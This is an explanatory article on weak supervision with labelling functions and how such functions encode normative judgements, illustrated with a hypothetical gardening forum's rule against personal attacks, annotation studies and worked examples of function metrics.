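# Weak supervision with labelling functions, and how it puts human normative judgements into training data

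## What weak supervision is and what makes a label normative

Weak supervision trains a machine-learning model on labels from cheap, imperfect sources instead of labels that people assign to each example by hand. A label is the answer the model should learn to produce, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The sources here are labelling functions, which are short rules, lookups or existing models. Each function takes an example and either returns a label, which counts as a vote, or abstains. A statistical procedure then combines the votes into training labels.

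Engineers developed weak supervision to teach models facts, such as which chemicals cause which diseases. People write the labelling functions, such as "if a sentence has this form, the answer is yes". They can write a function that labels comments as breaking a rule in the same way, so labelling functions can also put judgements about what is acceptable into training data.

### Why hand labels are a bottleneck

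Deep learning often needs tens of thousands to millions of labelled examples for the best results, according to *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017). Where labelling takes expertise, as with medical images or scientific papers, a specialist has to spend time on every example. In *Snorkel DryBell*, Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) describe the usual process from their experience at Google. Someone writes instructions that cover a wide range of edge cases, trains experts to apply them and waits, sometimes for months, for the labels. The labels then lose value as the application changes.

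Labels can suddenly become outdated when the definition of a category changes. One Google team had a classifier that detected references to a category of products, and a strategic decision widened the category to include many accessories and parts. The team would have had to relabel or discard every example that annotators had marked as outside the category. Reusing even the old positive labels slightly lowered the new classifier's score. Instead of relabelling the examples by hand, one developer wrote eight labelling functions. Some checked for keywords, some looked up translations of those keywords in ten languages, and some used an existing topic model to rule out plainly unrelated content.

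That case concerns a commercial category, and the people who built the system reported it themselves. But a change in norms damages old labels in the same way. If a forum that tolerated sarcasm last year forbids it this year, an unknown number of last year's labels are now wrong.

### The method in four steps

A hypothetical gardening forum has the rule "Members may attack an argument but must not demean the person who made it." Its moderators want a model to flag comments that break the rule, and they have a large archive of unlabelled comments.

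They begin by writing labelling functions. For a yes-or-no question a function λ takes an example x and returns 1 ("breaks the rule"), −1 ("keeps the rule") or 0 (abstains). Suppose that the moderators write three:

- The insult function votes "breaks" when a word from a list of insults stands within eight words of "you".
- The reported-speech function votes "keeps" when a phrase such as "called me" comes just before the insult.
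- The rudeness function runs an existing classifier of rude language. It votes "breaks" when the classifier's score is above 0.9, votes "keeps" when the score is below 0.1, and otherwise abstains.

Other common sources include databases, off-the-shelf text tools and individual crowd workers, according to *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022). A function can also use a language model as a grader, for instance by asking it whether the comment meets the stated rule.

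The next step is to run every function over the archive and collect the votes in the label matrix, a table with one row per example and one column per function.

| Comment | Insult | Reported speech | Rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot if you prune roses in July." | breaks | abstains | breaks |
| "He called me an idiot, and you all let it stand." | breaks | keeps | abstains |
| "Thanks, that worked." | abstains | abstains | keeps |
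| "Did your parents do your thinking for you too?" | abstains | abstains | abstains |

A function's coverage is the share of examples on which it votes. In this small sample, the insult function covers 50% of the examples and the reported-speech function covers 25%.

The moderators then have to combine the votes into one label per comment. A simple majority works for the comment about pruning roses but produces a tie for the complaint about being called an idiot. A label model is a statistical model that estimates how reliable each function is and weighs the votes accordingly. It does this without hand labels, using how the functions agree and disagree across the whole archive. Its output is a soft label, meaning a label expressed as a probability. If the label model estimates that the insult function is right 75% of the time and the reported-speech function is right 90% of the time, the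 complaint gets a soft label of 0.25 for "breaks the rule".

That figure assumes that half of all comments break the rule. If only a tenth do, the same two votes give about 0.04. The share of examples that truly belong to each class is called the class balance, and users often have to supply it. The basic model in *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) sets it to one half, and Zhang and colleagues list later label models that take it as an input.

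Last, the moderators train the final model, which the forum will use, on the comments and their soft labels. This model is usually a neural network, and the technical literature also calls it the end model or the discriminative model. Training treats a soft label of 0.25 as a quarter of a "breaks" and three quarters of a "keeps", so doubtful labels affect the model less than confident ones.

The moderators still need a gold set, a small set of examples with trusted human labels, for calibration and testing. Snorkel, the system that Ratner, Bach and colleagues built, is designed to be used with two labelled sets, one for development and another kept hidden until testing. Both can be orders of magnitude smaller than a training set.

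The same steps apply to chatbots, where the item to label is often a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt. The label marks which answer is better. The final model may then be a reward model, whose scores for answers are used to guide the chatbot's training.

### Why train a model at all

The moderators could label each new comment by running their three functions and combining the votes. The main reason to train a final model is that the functions don't cover every comment. For example, none of them votes on "Did your parents do your thinking for you too?", because it contains no word from the insult list and its rudeness score falls in the middle. The final model is trained on the full text of thousands of comments, so it can learn wording that tends to occur with the functions' labels but isn't in any rule.

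Ratner and colleagues report a case of this kind from their 2017 work on chemicals and diseases. All 33 of their labelling functions abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". A neural network they had trained on the soft labels still correctly identified it as a report that magnesium caused the disease. This is a single example that the developers chose, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

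Ratner and colleagues proved in 2016 that, for a fixed set of labelling functions, the final model's error can fall with the number of unlabelled examples at the same rate as it normally falls with labelled ones. One condition of the proof is that once the votes are known, the features of the text give no further information about the true label. The magnesium sentence breaks that condition, because its wording gave plenty of information about the label and its votes gave none. The theorem therefore explains why more unlabelled text helps where the functions vote, but whether the model succeeds where they all abstain has to be tested by experiment.

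A more practical reason is that some rules cannot run in a live product. Bach and colleagues describe sources that are too slow, too expensive or too private to consult for each decision. In one application they used 140 such sources, including graphs of relationships between entities, to label past events. They then trained a neural network that needs only the signals available when an event occurs. The forum could likewise use members' private complaint records to label old comments, then train a model that takes only the comment as input.

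### Where the method came from

The statistics predate today's large-scale machine learning. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate in patient records, even when the patient's "true" response is unavailable. Researchers later used the technique in crowdsourcing, where they bought labels from many non-experts and had to work out whose to trust.

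Distant supervision contributed the idea that labels can come from something other than a person. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that extracts facts from text, such as who directed which film. To train it, the researchers took 1.8 million known facts from Freebase, a public database, searched Wikipedia for sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact, and assumed that such sentences were likely to express the fact. The assumption holds for "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" but fails for "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France", which mentions Nantes and France without saying where Nantes is. With enough text these errors mattered less, and the system extracted 10,000 new facts, about two thirds of them correct.

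Data programming, which Ratner, De Sa and colleagues introduced at Stanford in 2016, brought both lines together. A labelling function can be a database lookup, a crowd worker or a handwritten rule. Crowdsourcing theory had mostly considered many workers who each label a few examples, whereas data programming relies on a few functions that each label a large part of the data. Ratner and colleagues also describe a function's purpose by what its author wants. It need not be perfectly accurate; it "represents a pattern that the user wishes to impart to their model".

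Snorkel followed in 2017 as the first complete system for the method. In its developers' tests, models trained with it performed nearly as well as models trained on large hand-labelled sets. Google's version, Snorkel DryBell, came a year later. *SALUS* (2026) applies the same approach to find errors in benchmarks that test whether a model can turn plain-language questions into database queries. Expert review of every answer would cost too much, and no single automatic check is reliable enough, so the system treats each check as a labelling function and combines their results.

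"Weak supervision" also has two other meanings. Some writers use it as a synonym for semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a small set of trusted labels together with a large unlabelled set. Others use it for training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman systems, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses its limits mathematically.

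### Descriptive and normative labels

A norm is a standard that requires, allows or forbids something. The traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* has five such statuses, including the obligatory, the permissible and the impermissible. The gardening forum's rule uses two of these, since it permits attacking arguments and forbids demeaning people.

A descriptive label records a fact about an example, while a normative label records a judgement about whether the example breaks a norm. The descriptive label "contains an insult" is correct for the comment "He called me an idiot, and you all let it stand". On most readings of a rule against insults, the normative label "keeps the rule" is also correct, because the writer repeats the insult to complain about it.

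Verdicts still rest on facts. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) point out that human systems of rules attach judgements to factual conditions, and that a sound decision can cite the condition that justifies it. A labelling function has the same form. Anyone can check whether an insult appears near the word "you", but somebody has to decide that this counts towards "breaks the rule". The step from fact to verdict can go wrong even when the rule spells out the facts. Balagopalan and colleagues found more violations when they asked people only about the relevant features and derived the verdicts by formula than when they asked people whether the rule was broken.

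Labelling functions appeal to people who want to encode norms because they can read, dispute and change the decision. Fifty thousand hand-labelled comments record the annotators' verdicts but not their reasons. A member who reads the insult function can object that it punishes victims for reporting abuse, and the moderators can respond by adding the reported-speech function and relabelling the whole archive. The label model can also help find weak spots. At Google, developers used its reliability estimates to find low-quality sources they had not known about, which they repaired or removed.

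This openness has limits. A labelling function may be any program, and the forum's rudeness function wraps a classifier that outputs labels without reasons, as a silent annotator would. The final model is even harder to interpret, and when it flags a comment on which every function abstained, there is no written rule to cite. People can inspect what the moderators tried to teach the model, but they need to test the model to find out whether it learned it.

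### The assumption of one true answer

A deeper difficulty is the statistical assumption that each example has a single true label. Dawid and Skene's observers were all trying to record the same fact about the same patient, and label models kept this assumption. In the standard formulation that Zhang and colleagues give, nobody observes the true label and each function votes on it, so when two functions disagree, at least one is wrong.

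This is reasonable for a sentence about magnesium, which either reports that the drug caused the disease or does not. But two careful moderators may read the question "Did your parents do your thinking for you too?" differently without disputing any fact, one as banter and the other as a demeaning remark. If each writes a function that expresses their reading, the label model treats the difference as error and tends to give less weight to whichever function agrees less with the rest. A soft label of 0.7 then represents a 70% chance that the comment truly breaks the rule. It does not represent the share of members who think so, which may be what the forum wants to know when a rule is contested.

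Ratner and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a labelling function has a simple criterion of success, which is whether it labels data correctly. When a label applies a norm, someone must first settle who decides what is correct. As Balagopalan and colleagues observe, there is often no ground truth about what counts as dehumanising speech, and legal systems resolve such disagreements by procedure, for example by requiring a unanimous jury. The forum could define the true label as the ruling of a panel of three moderators, which would again give the statistics a single target. But the labelling functions could agree with one another and still disagree with the panel, so the forum needs a gold set labelled by the panel to check them.

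## Deciding which judgement the labels record

Before anyone writes a labelling function, the forum has to decide which question a label answers and whose answer counts, and list the exceptions. It should choose the question carefully, because several questions about the same comment sound alike. Here are four that the moderators could ask about the complaint "He called me an idiot, and you all let it stand."

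| Question | Likely answer | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Does the comment contain an insult? | Yes | A fact about the text |
| Do you personally find it offensive? | Varies from reader to reader | One reader's opinion |
| Would most members object to it? | Probably not | A prediction about people |
| Does it break the forum's rule? | No, on most readings | A verdict |

A model learns to predict whichever judgement its labels record, so a forum that wants to enforce a rule needs labels that record whether each post breaks that rule.

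### Enforcing one view or collecting many

People often disagree about a label without anyone making a mistake. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, describe two ways to handle this. In prescriptive annotation, dataset creators write one view into guidelines and ask annotators to apply it, even if they disagree. In descriptive annotation, the creators ask annotators for their own views and keep the differences. "Descriptive" here means that the annotation surveys what people believe, which is a different sense from the one in "descriptive label".

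A social media company that has to apply its content policy needs prescriptive annotation, and a researcher who studies how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues consider neither superior. They criticise datasets whose creators never chose between the two. Such datasets neither apply one view consistently nor show clearly how views differ.

They also ran a small experiment to test the effect of guidelines. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts.

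| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 means everyone agrees. Asking about "criteria" made no difference by itself, and annotators who had only a short definition seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines produced the agreement, which shows that annotators can apply a stated view consistently but doesn't show whether the view is a good one.

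Each approach has drawbacks. A representative survey of opinion needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each example; one project that Röttger and colleagues cite recruited 641 people and covered only 15 examples. It is also hard to tell a sincere difference of belief from a mistake. Under prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the team can correct either. But no guidelines cover every case, so some personal judgement always remains.

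Labelling functions are prescriptive by construction, because whoever writes one decides in advance what a feature of the text counts towards, and the function applies that decision to every comment it covers. Twenty annotators may disagree about a sarcastic comment, but a keyword rule always returns its writer's answer. Even when a team uses individual crowd workers as labelling functions, the label model merges their opinions into a single answer and loses the variety that a survey is meant to record.

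Some functions also enforce a view that nobody at the forum chose. If the rudeness function uses a classifier trained on annotators' personal reactions, its votes will reproduce those reactions. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A forum that borrowed a classifier trained on such ratings could penalise a dialect while believing it was enforcing a rule about insults.

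### What happens when facts stand in for verdicts

A team that has settled on one view can still collect it in two ways. It can ask annotators which of the rule's conditions are present and work out the verdict by formula, or it can ask them whether the item breaks the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues compared these methods using four fictional codes, each broken by any item with at least one of three features. The first method produced more violations.

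| Code | Items | Features that break the code |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meal policy | Photos of meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Apartment pet code | Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
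| Forum comment guidelines | Comments from internet boards | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers recruited 3,373 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a participant marked at least one feature as present. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their verdict. Nobody took part in both conditions for the same code.

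The factual labels overstated violations relative to the other group's labels under all four codes, which suggests that applying a rule involves more than spotting its features. The average excess was below 8 percentage points for outfits and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. When the researchers tested each item separately, the two conditions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals. Among meals whose features were in dispute, the figure was 63%.

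Participants who were judging the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, so the excess doesn't come only from the formula, which turns a single doubtful tick into a violation. Missing context doesn't explain it either. In a third condition, the researchers told participants the purpose of the features (for example, to assess whether a comment was "respectful") but withheld the rule. The gap remained, and among comments the share with significantly different labels rose from about 4% to 10%.

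Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label and tested them on new items with normative labels. They used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, for the photos and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often flagged items that people had cleared. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it would from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model raised it by 2.1%. However, the comment models varied a good deal between runs, and some of their accuracy gaps were not significant in every statistical test.

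Nobody has established why people judge more leniently than they describe. The researchers found no significant change when they asked whether items complied with a rule rather than violated it, or when they asked for the verdict after the features. Prejudice against particular groups is an unlikely cause when the items are dogs and meals. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, may hurt someone. Balagopalan told MIT News that the team had not explicitly tested the cause, as Zewe reports in *Study*.

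The factual labels may not have been wrong. They "overstated" violations only if the direct verdicts are the standard. Balagopalan and colleagues defend that standard for systems meant to reproduce human judgement, but they leave open whether people ought to establish the facts first and then apply logic. A school that wants its dress code enforced to the letter might prefer the formula and regard people's leniency as the error. It should then know that it is choosing stricter enforcement than people would deliver if it handed them the rule.

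The gaps may be larger or smaller in other settings. All the participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or Canada, and the team told Zewe it wanted to run a similar study with experts such as doctors and lawyers. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so their sets probably contained more borderline cases than an ordinary archive.

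### The consequence for labelling functions

Balagopalan and colleagues did not test labelling functions, so applying their findings to them is an inference. Most functions detect facts, as the participants in the descriptive condition did. If people would excuse some of the comments that the insult function flags, the function will label too many comments as violations. If several functions make the same mistake, the label model will rate them as accurate because they agree, and only human verdicts can reveal the problem.

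The forum's result may well differ from the experiment's. People who write functions know the rule, so they can make the functions abstain on close calls or vote "keeps". Matching a keyword also doesn't involve forming an impression, as deciding whether a dog is large does. And functions can flag too little, as when all three miss "Did your parents do your thinking for you too?" The experiment gives the forum a good reason to look for excess flags, but it can't be used to predict how many there will be.

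Language models acting as graders show a related gap. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge 500 conversations between people and AI systems against a simplified version of the 57 rules that OpenAI publishes for its own models, both one rule at a time and all at once. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

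Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules received significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency when the rule was judged as part of the full set. With two rules, the verdict on the set contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57 rules it did so in 40% to 80%. The parallel with the human study is loose, since Liao and colleagues asked for verdicts in both settings and had no human verdicts to show which setting was right. Still, a team that uses a grader as a labelling function will probably get more "breaks" votes if it asks about one rule at a time.

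Writing exceptions down seems to help. Liao and colleagues used a program to revise the rules while keeping the judge fixed. The two best versions both added an explicit order of priority and exemptions for certain rules. They removed the contradiction in 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations and introduced one in 4.0%. The revisions changed several things at once, so the exemptions may explain only part of the improvement. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), moving an exception within a policy changed 6% to 9% of model judges' verdicts, although the policy's meaning stayed the same. The forum should therefore use one fixed wording of its rule for every grader and annotator.

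### Asking language models what is likely and what should be

A grader's answer also depends on whether they are asked for a prediction or a verdict. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 697 scenarios about hiring, housing and four other areas. Each scenario has two candidates with identical qualifications but different demographics. The researchers asked six models who was likely to do better and who should do better. They treated an equal outcome as the target for the "should" question, but accepted that a prediction may reflect real discrimination.

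The main score is the share of equal answers to "should" minus the share of equal answers to "likely". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, so both separated the two questions fairly well. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, meaning it gave equal answers slightly more often when predicting. Part of that result came from the prompt, which in 255 scenarios told the model to select one candidate when deciding. Without that instruction, the score was 0.02. Wording also affected the other models. Removing single words such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt changed average scores by up to 0.46.

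*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a similar test with crimes of varying severity, committed by anyone from a stranger to a relative of the witness. Six models answered "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?" They nearly always said reporting was right, with median rates above 90%. They predicted that people would report much less often, and less often still when the culprit was close to the witness. Their answers to the third question mostly matched their answers to the first.

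Training may push models towards verdicts even when the task is prediction. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a version its developer had trained further to give responses people approve of. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions people had made in games such as bargaining and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, where people behave more as textbook theory recommends, the further-trained versions predicted better about four times as often as the base models. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this training helps models predict behaviour people endorse but makes them worse at predicting retaliation and other responses that build up over repeated play.

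For the forum, this makes "Would most members object?" a poor substitute for "Does this break the rule?" A grader may answer the first question with its view of what members ought to object to, and the moderators could not tell from the label that it had done so. Asking for the verdict directly avoids that confusion, but the verdict may still differ from a human one. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), open-source models tended to rate situations as more wrong than people did, and Claude rated them as less wrong.

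### The forum's rule and its gold set

The moderators now revise their rule so that it states the exception for reporting abuse:

> Members may attack an argument but not a person. They may quote an attack in order to report it.

The earlier wording protected only the person who had made the argument. The new wording protects anyone, including a neighbour or a gardening book's author. The member who wrote "He called me an idiot" can also cite it.

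The exception will be hard to automate. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had trained native speakers label 540,000 tweets under Twitter's written policy on hateful conduct, with three people labelling each tweet. Some of the harmless tweets that classifiers gave high hate scores only quoted or mentioned hate. The forum's exception adds a further difficulty because it depends on purpose, and a member can quote an insult in the same words to report it or to enjoy it again. Balagopalan and colleagues deliberately kept intent out of their codes, so their results offer little guidance on how consistently people would apply this part of the rule.

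The forum also has to decide whose verdict is final. Its panel of three moderators is the obvious choice because moderators already enforce the rule, but members who receive most of the attacks may see things that moderators miss. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one view risks disregarding minority beliefs when marginalised people have no part in the choice. The forum can invite such members to help write the guidelines the panel will apply and to settle foreseeable cases, such as whether "only an idiot would prune in July" attacks a person.

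To build the gold set, each panellist reads a comment in its thread and answers the normative question, "Does this comment break the rule?" The form shows the full rule, including the exception, and then asks which part of the rule justifies the verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the order of verdict and reasons made no significant difference, so the forum can ask for either first, as long as it never asks for the features alone and computes the verdict from them.

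Violations may be rare, so a random sample of comments may contain too few for a useful test. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, 1,000 random comments would contain about three violations. The forum should therefore add comments that members have reported, comments with words from the insult list and comments that quote insults. It should also mark which comments came from the random draw, since only those give a fair estimate of the class balance.

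Annotators need practice before their labels count. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how well models apply moderation rules to images and text, annotators first labelled a shared pilot set independently. They then discussed their disagreements with an adjudicator and refined the definitions. The project's agreement figures exclude the pilot cases, which the annotators had already discussed.

After the pilot, the panellists label independently and then resolve their disagreements. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes this process for posts from the social network Bluesky. Two annotators disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. Discussion resolved 21 of them and improved the guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other 10. The two also disagreed on 163 of the posts that Bluesky had moderated. Most disagreements across the dataset concerned rudeness, intolerance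 or threats. The forum's rule covers similar behaviour, so the panel should expect many disagreements too. If a discussion changes the guidelines, the panel has to recheck the comments it labelled under the old wording.

The forum should store each panellist's first vote alongside the final verdict, because the votes show which comments divided the panel. It should also hide the labelling functions' votes from the panel. A panellist who knows that the insult function voted "breaks" may go along with it, and the functions would then look more accurate than they are.

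## Writing labelling functions from a written norm

The moderators now have a rule and a gold set with the panel's verdicts. They split the gold set into a hidden test set and a development set, which the function writers may read. The writers split the rule into clauses, list signs of each clause that a program can detect, and write a function for each sign. They then run all the functions on the development set, read the errors, revise, and repeat the process.

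### Splitting the rule into clauses

The revised rule contains two permissions, one prohibition and one condition on purpose.

| Clause | Signs a program can detect | A comment that defeats the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Members may attack an argument | A harsh word describes "argument", "advice" or "idea" | "That is a stupid idea, even for you." |
| They may not attack a person | An insult near "you"; a word from the moderators' list; a high toxicity score | "You would be an idiot not to enter those dahlias." |
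| They may quote an attack | Quotation marks; "called me" | "You are a real 'genius'." |
| The purpose must be to report it | "Please remove this" | "Please remove this? Never, it made my day." |

Each sign only approximates its clause, and some clauses have no good sign. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), which studies cheap ways to moderate comments, lists three cues that a word list cannot capture: sarcasm, coded language and whether a comment targets a person. The forum's prohibition depends on the last one.

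Whoever turns clauses into signs also settles questions the rule leaves open. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a regulation that computers enforce using tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. The regulation's text is often unclear, so in practice programmers, not legislators, decide what is legally correct.

Even simple rules leave such questions open. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, using a car's recorded speed on a commute of about an hour. Robohub reported that the programmers had to consider matters they had not expected. One might be whether two seconds above the limit count as an offence. Such matters arise even though speeding looks easy to automate because a driver is liable whatever the reason, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains. The forum's developer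 will face many such questions and should take them to the panel.

### Kinds of function

The simplest labelling functions match patterns or keywords. Ratner and colleagues wrote one that looks for the word "causes" between a chemical and a disease. It votes "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing.

Other functions look things up in a knowledge base. Ratner and colleagues made two functions from a database of chemicals and diseases. One votes "true" on pairs the database lists under "Causes", and the other votes "false" on pairs it lists under "Treats". A function for the gardening forum could look up plant names and vote "no attack" when the only rude word in a comment is part of a plant's name, such as bastard toadflax or dumb cane.

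A function can also use an existing classifier trained for a related task. Snorkel's introductory tutorial labels YouTube comments as spam or not spam. One of its functions runs a ready-made sentiment tool and votes "not spam" when the comment is very positive. Sentiment may be related closely enough to spam for the vote to help.

Crowd workers can supply votes too. Ratner and colleagues treated each worker as a separate labelling function in a test where 20 people graded the sentiment of each tweet about the weather. The forum could likewise treat each member who uses the "report" button as a function that votes "attack" on the comments that member reports and abstains on the rest.

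Document-level functions use context beyond the item being labelled. *skweak* (Lison, Barnes and Hubin, 2021) describes a toolkit with one such function. If a name occurs several times in an article, it probably refers to the same type of thing each time, so the function gives every occurrence the majority label. On the forum, such a function could search the thread for the words a member has quoted and check that someone else wrote them first.

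Combining several kinds of labelling function usually works better than relying on one kind. Lison and colleagues tested 52 functions on finding names, dates and amounts of money in 318 *Wall Street Journal* articles. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the system finds) and has a maximum of 1.

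| Functions in use | F1 for single words | F1 for whole names |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten patterns only | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Lookups only | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Existing models only | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| All except document-level | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| All | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The document-level functions added almost nothing here, perhaps because they duplicated the others. Adding a new kind of function can also do some harm. When Ratner and colleagues added database lookups to their text patterns, recall rose from 42.4% to 54.1%, but precision fell from 42.3% to 37.5%. They counted this as progress because F1 rose by two points. A forum that made the same trade would catch more attacks but also accuse more innocent members, and F1 does not measure whether that is worthwhile for the forum.

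### Three functions for the forum

The moderators now replace the rough functions they started with. A vote of "attack" means the comment breaks the rule, and "no attack" means it doesn't, so a permitted quotation counts as "no attack".

Function A looks for an insult aimed at "you". It includes the earlier check for reported speech.

```
function A(comment):
    if no insult stands within 8 words of "you":
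        abstain
    if "called me" or "said I was" comes just before the insult:
        vote "no attack"
    otherwise:
        vote "attack"
```

Function B uses a list of words that the moderators have often deleted, such as "idiot", "troll" and "clown". It ignores text inside quotation marks, except to check whether a listed word occurs only there.

```
function B(comment):
    own_words = comment without the text in quotation marks
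    if own_words contains a listed word:
        vote "attack"
    if the quoted text contains a listed word:
        vote "no attack"
    otherwise:
        abstain
```

Function C applies the rudeness function's cut-offs to an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier, which gives each comment a score between 0 and 1.

```
function C(comment):
    score = toxicity_classifier(comment)
    if score is above 0.9:
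        vote "attack"
    if score is below 0.1:
        vote "no attack"
    otherwise:
        abstain
```

Like the rudeness function, C gets its standards from the classifier's training data. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) warns that such classifiers can produce too many false alarms when people discuss groups often targeted by hate. The raters' outlook matters too, though less. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people who thought toxic content was a very frequent problem had 1.125 times the odds of flagging a comment, compared with people who didn't think it was a problem.

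### Measuring the functions on ten comments

The moderators run all three functions on a development set of ten fictional comments. A real set would hold hundreds, but ten are enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers in brackets are the classifier's scores.

| | Comment | A | B | C | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are an idiot if you prune roses in July. | attack | attack | attack (0.96) | attack |
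| 2 | He called me an idiot, and you all let it stand. | no attack | attack | abstains (0.71) | no attack |
| 3 | Thanks, that worked. | abstains | abstains | no attack (0.02) | no attack |
| 4 | Did your parents do your thinking for you too? | abstains | abstains | abstains (0.44) | attack |
| 5 | She wrote "you clueless troll" under my photo. Please remove it. | attack | no attack | attack (0.92) | no attack |
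| 6 | That is a stupid argument, and I will tell you why. | attack | abstains | abstains (0.78) | no attack |
| 7 | The new moderator is a clown. | abstains | attack | abstains (0.85) | attack |
| 8 | My neighbour works as a clown and grows superb dahlias. | abstains | attack | no attack (0.08) | no attack |
| 9 | You could try wool pellets against slugs. | abstains | abstains | no attack (0.03) | no attack |
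| 10 | Bless you for trying. Perhaps plastic flowers would suit you. | abstains | abstains | no attack (0.06) | attack |

Besides coverage, the documentation for Snorkel defines three measures for each function:

- Overlap is the share of all examples on which the function votes and at least one other function also votes.
- Conflict is the share of all examples on which it votes and at least one other function votes differently.
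- Accuracy is the share of its votes that match the trusted labels. Abstentions don't count.

Function A votes on four of the ten comments (1, 2, 5 and 6), so its coverage is 40%. Another function also votes on comments 1, 2 and 5, so A's overlap is 30%. Function B contradicts A on comments 2 and 5, so A's conflict is 20%. The panel agrees with A on comments 1 and 2, which are half of A's votes.

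| Function | Coverage | Overlap | Conflict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 50% (2 of 4) |
| B | 50% | 40% | 30% | 60% (3 of 5) |
| C | 60% | 30% | 20% | 67% (4 of 6) |

Only accuracy needs human verdicts. The moderators can compute the other three measures over the whole unlabelled archive.

Accuracy can also mislead. C has the highest accuracy but catches only one of the four attacks, and three of its four correct votes are on plainly harmless comments. A function that always voted "no attack" would score 60% here. The moderators should therefore measure accuracy separately for "attack" and "no attack" votes. C is right on one of two "attack" votes and three of four "no attack" votes.

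### Reading the errors and revising

On comment 5, A and C both wrongly treat the quoted insult as the member's own words. On comment 6, A finds "stupid" near "you", although the word describes an argument, which the rule allows members to attack. The moderators fix both of A's errors by making it delete quoted text first and abstain when the insult describes an argument or idea. A now votes only on comments 1 and 2. Its accuracy rises to 100%, but its coverage falls to 20%. Two votes are weak evidence of accuracy, especially on the comments that prompted the repair, so the moderators should check the new version on other comments in the development set.

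B's errors are harder to fix. Removing "clown" from the list would correct B's label for comment 8, but B would then miss the real attack in comment 7. The moderators can instead keep the word and let other functions outvote B.

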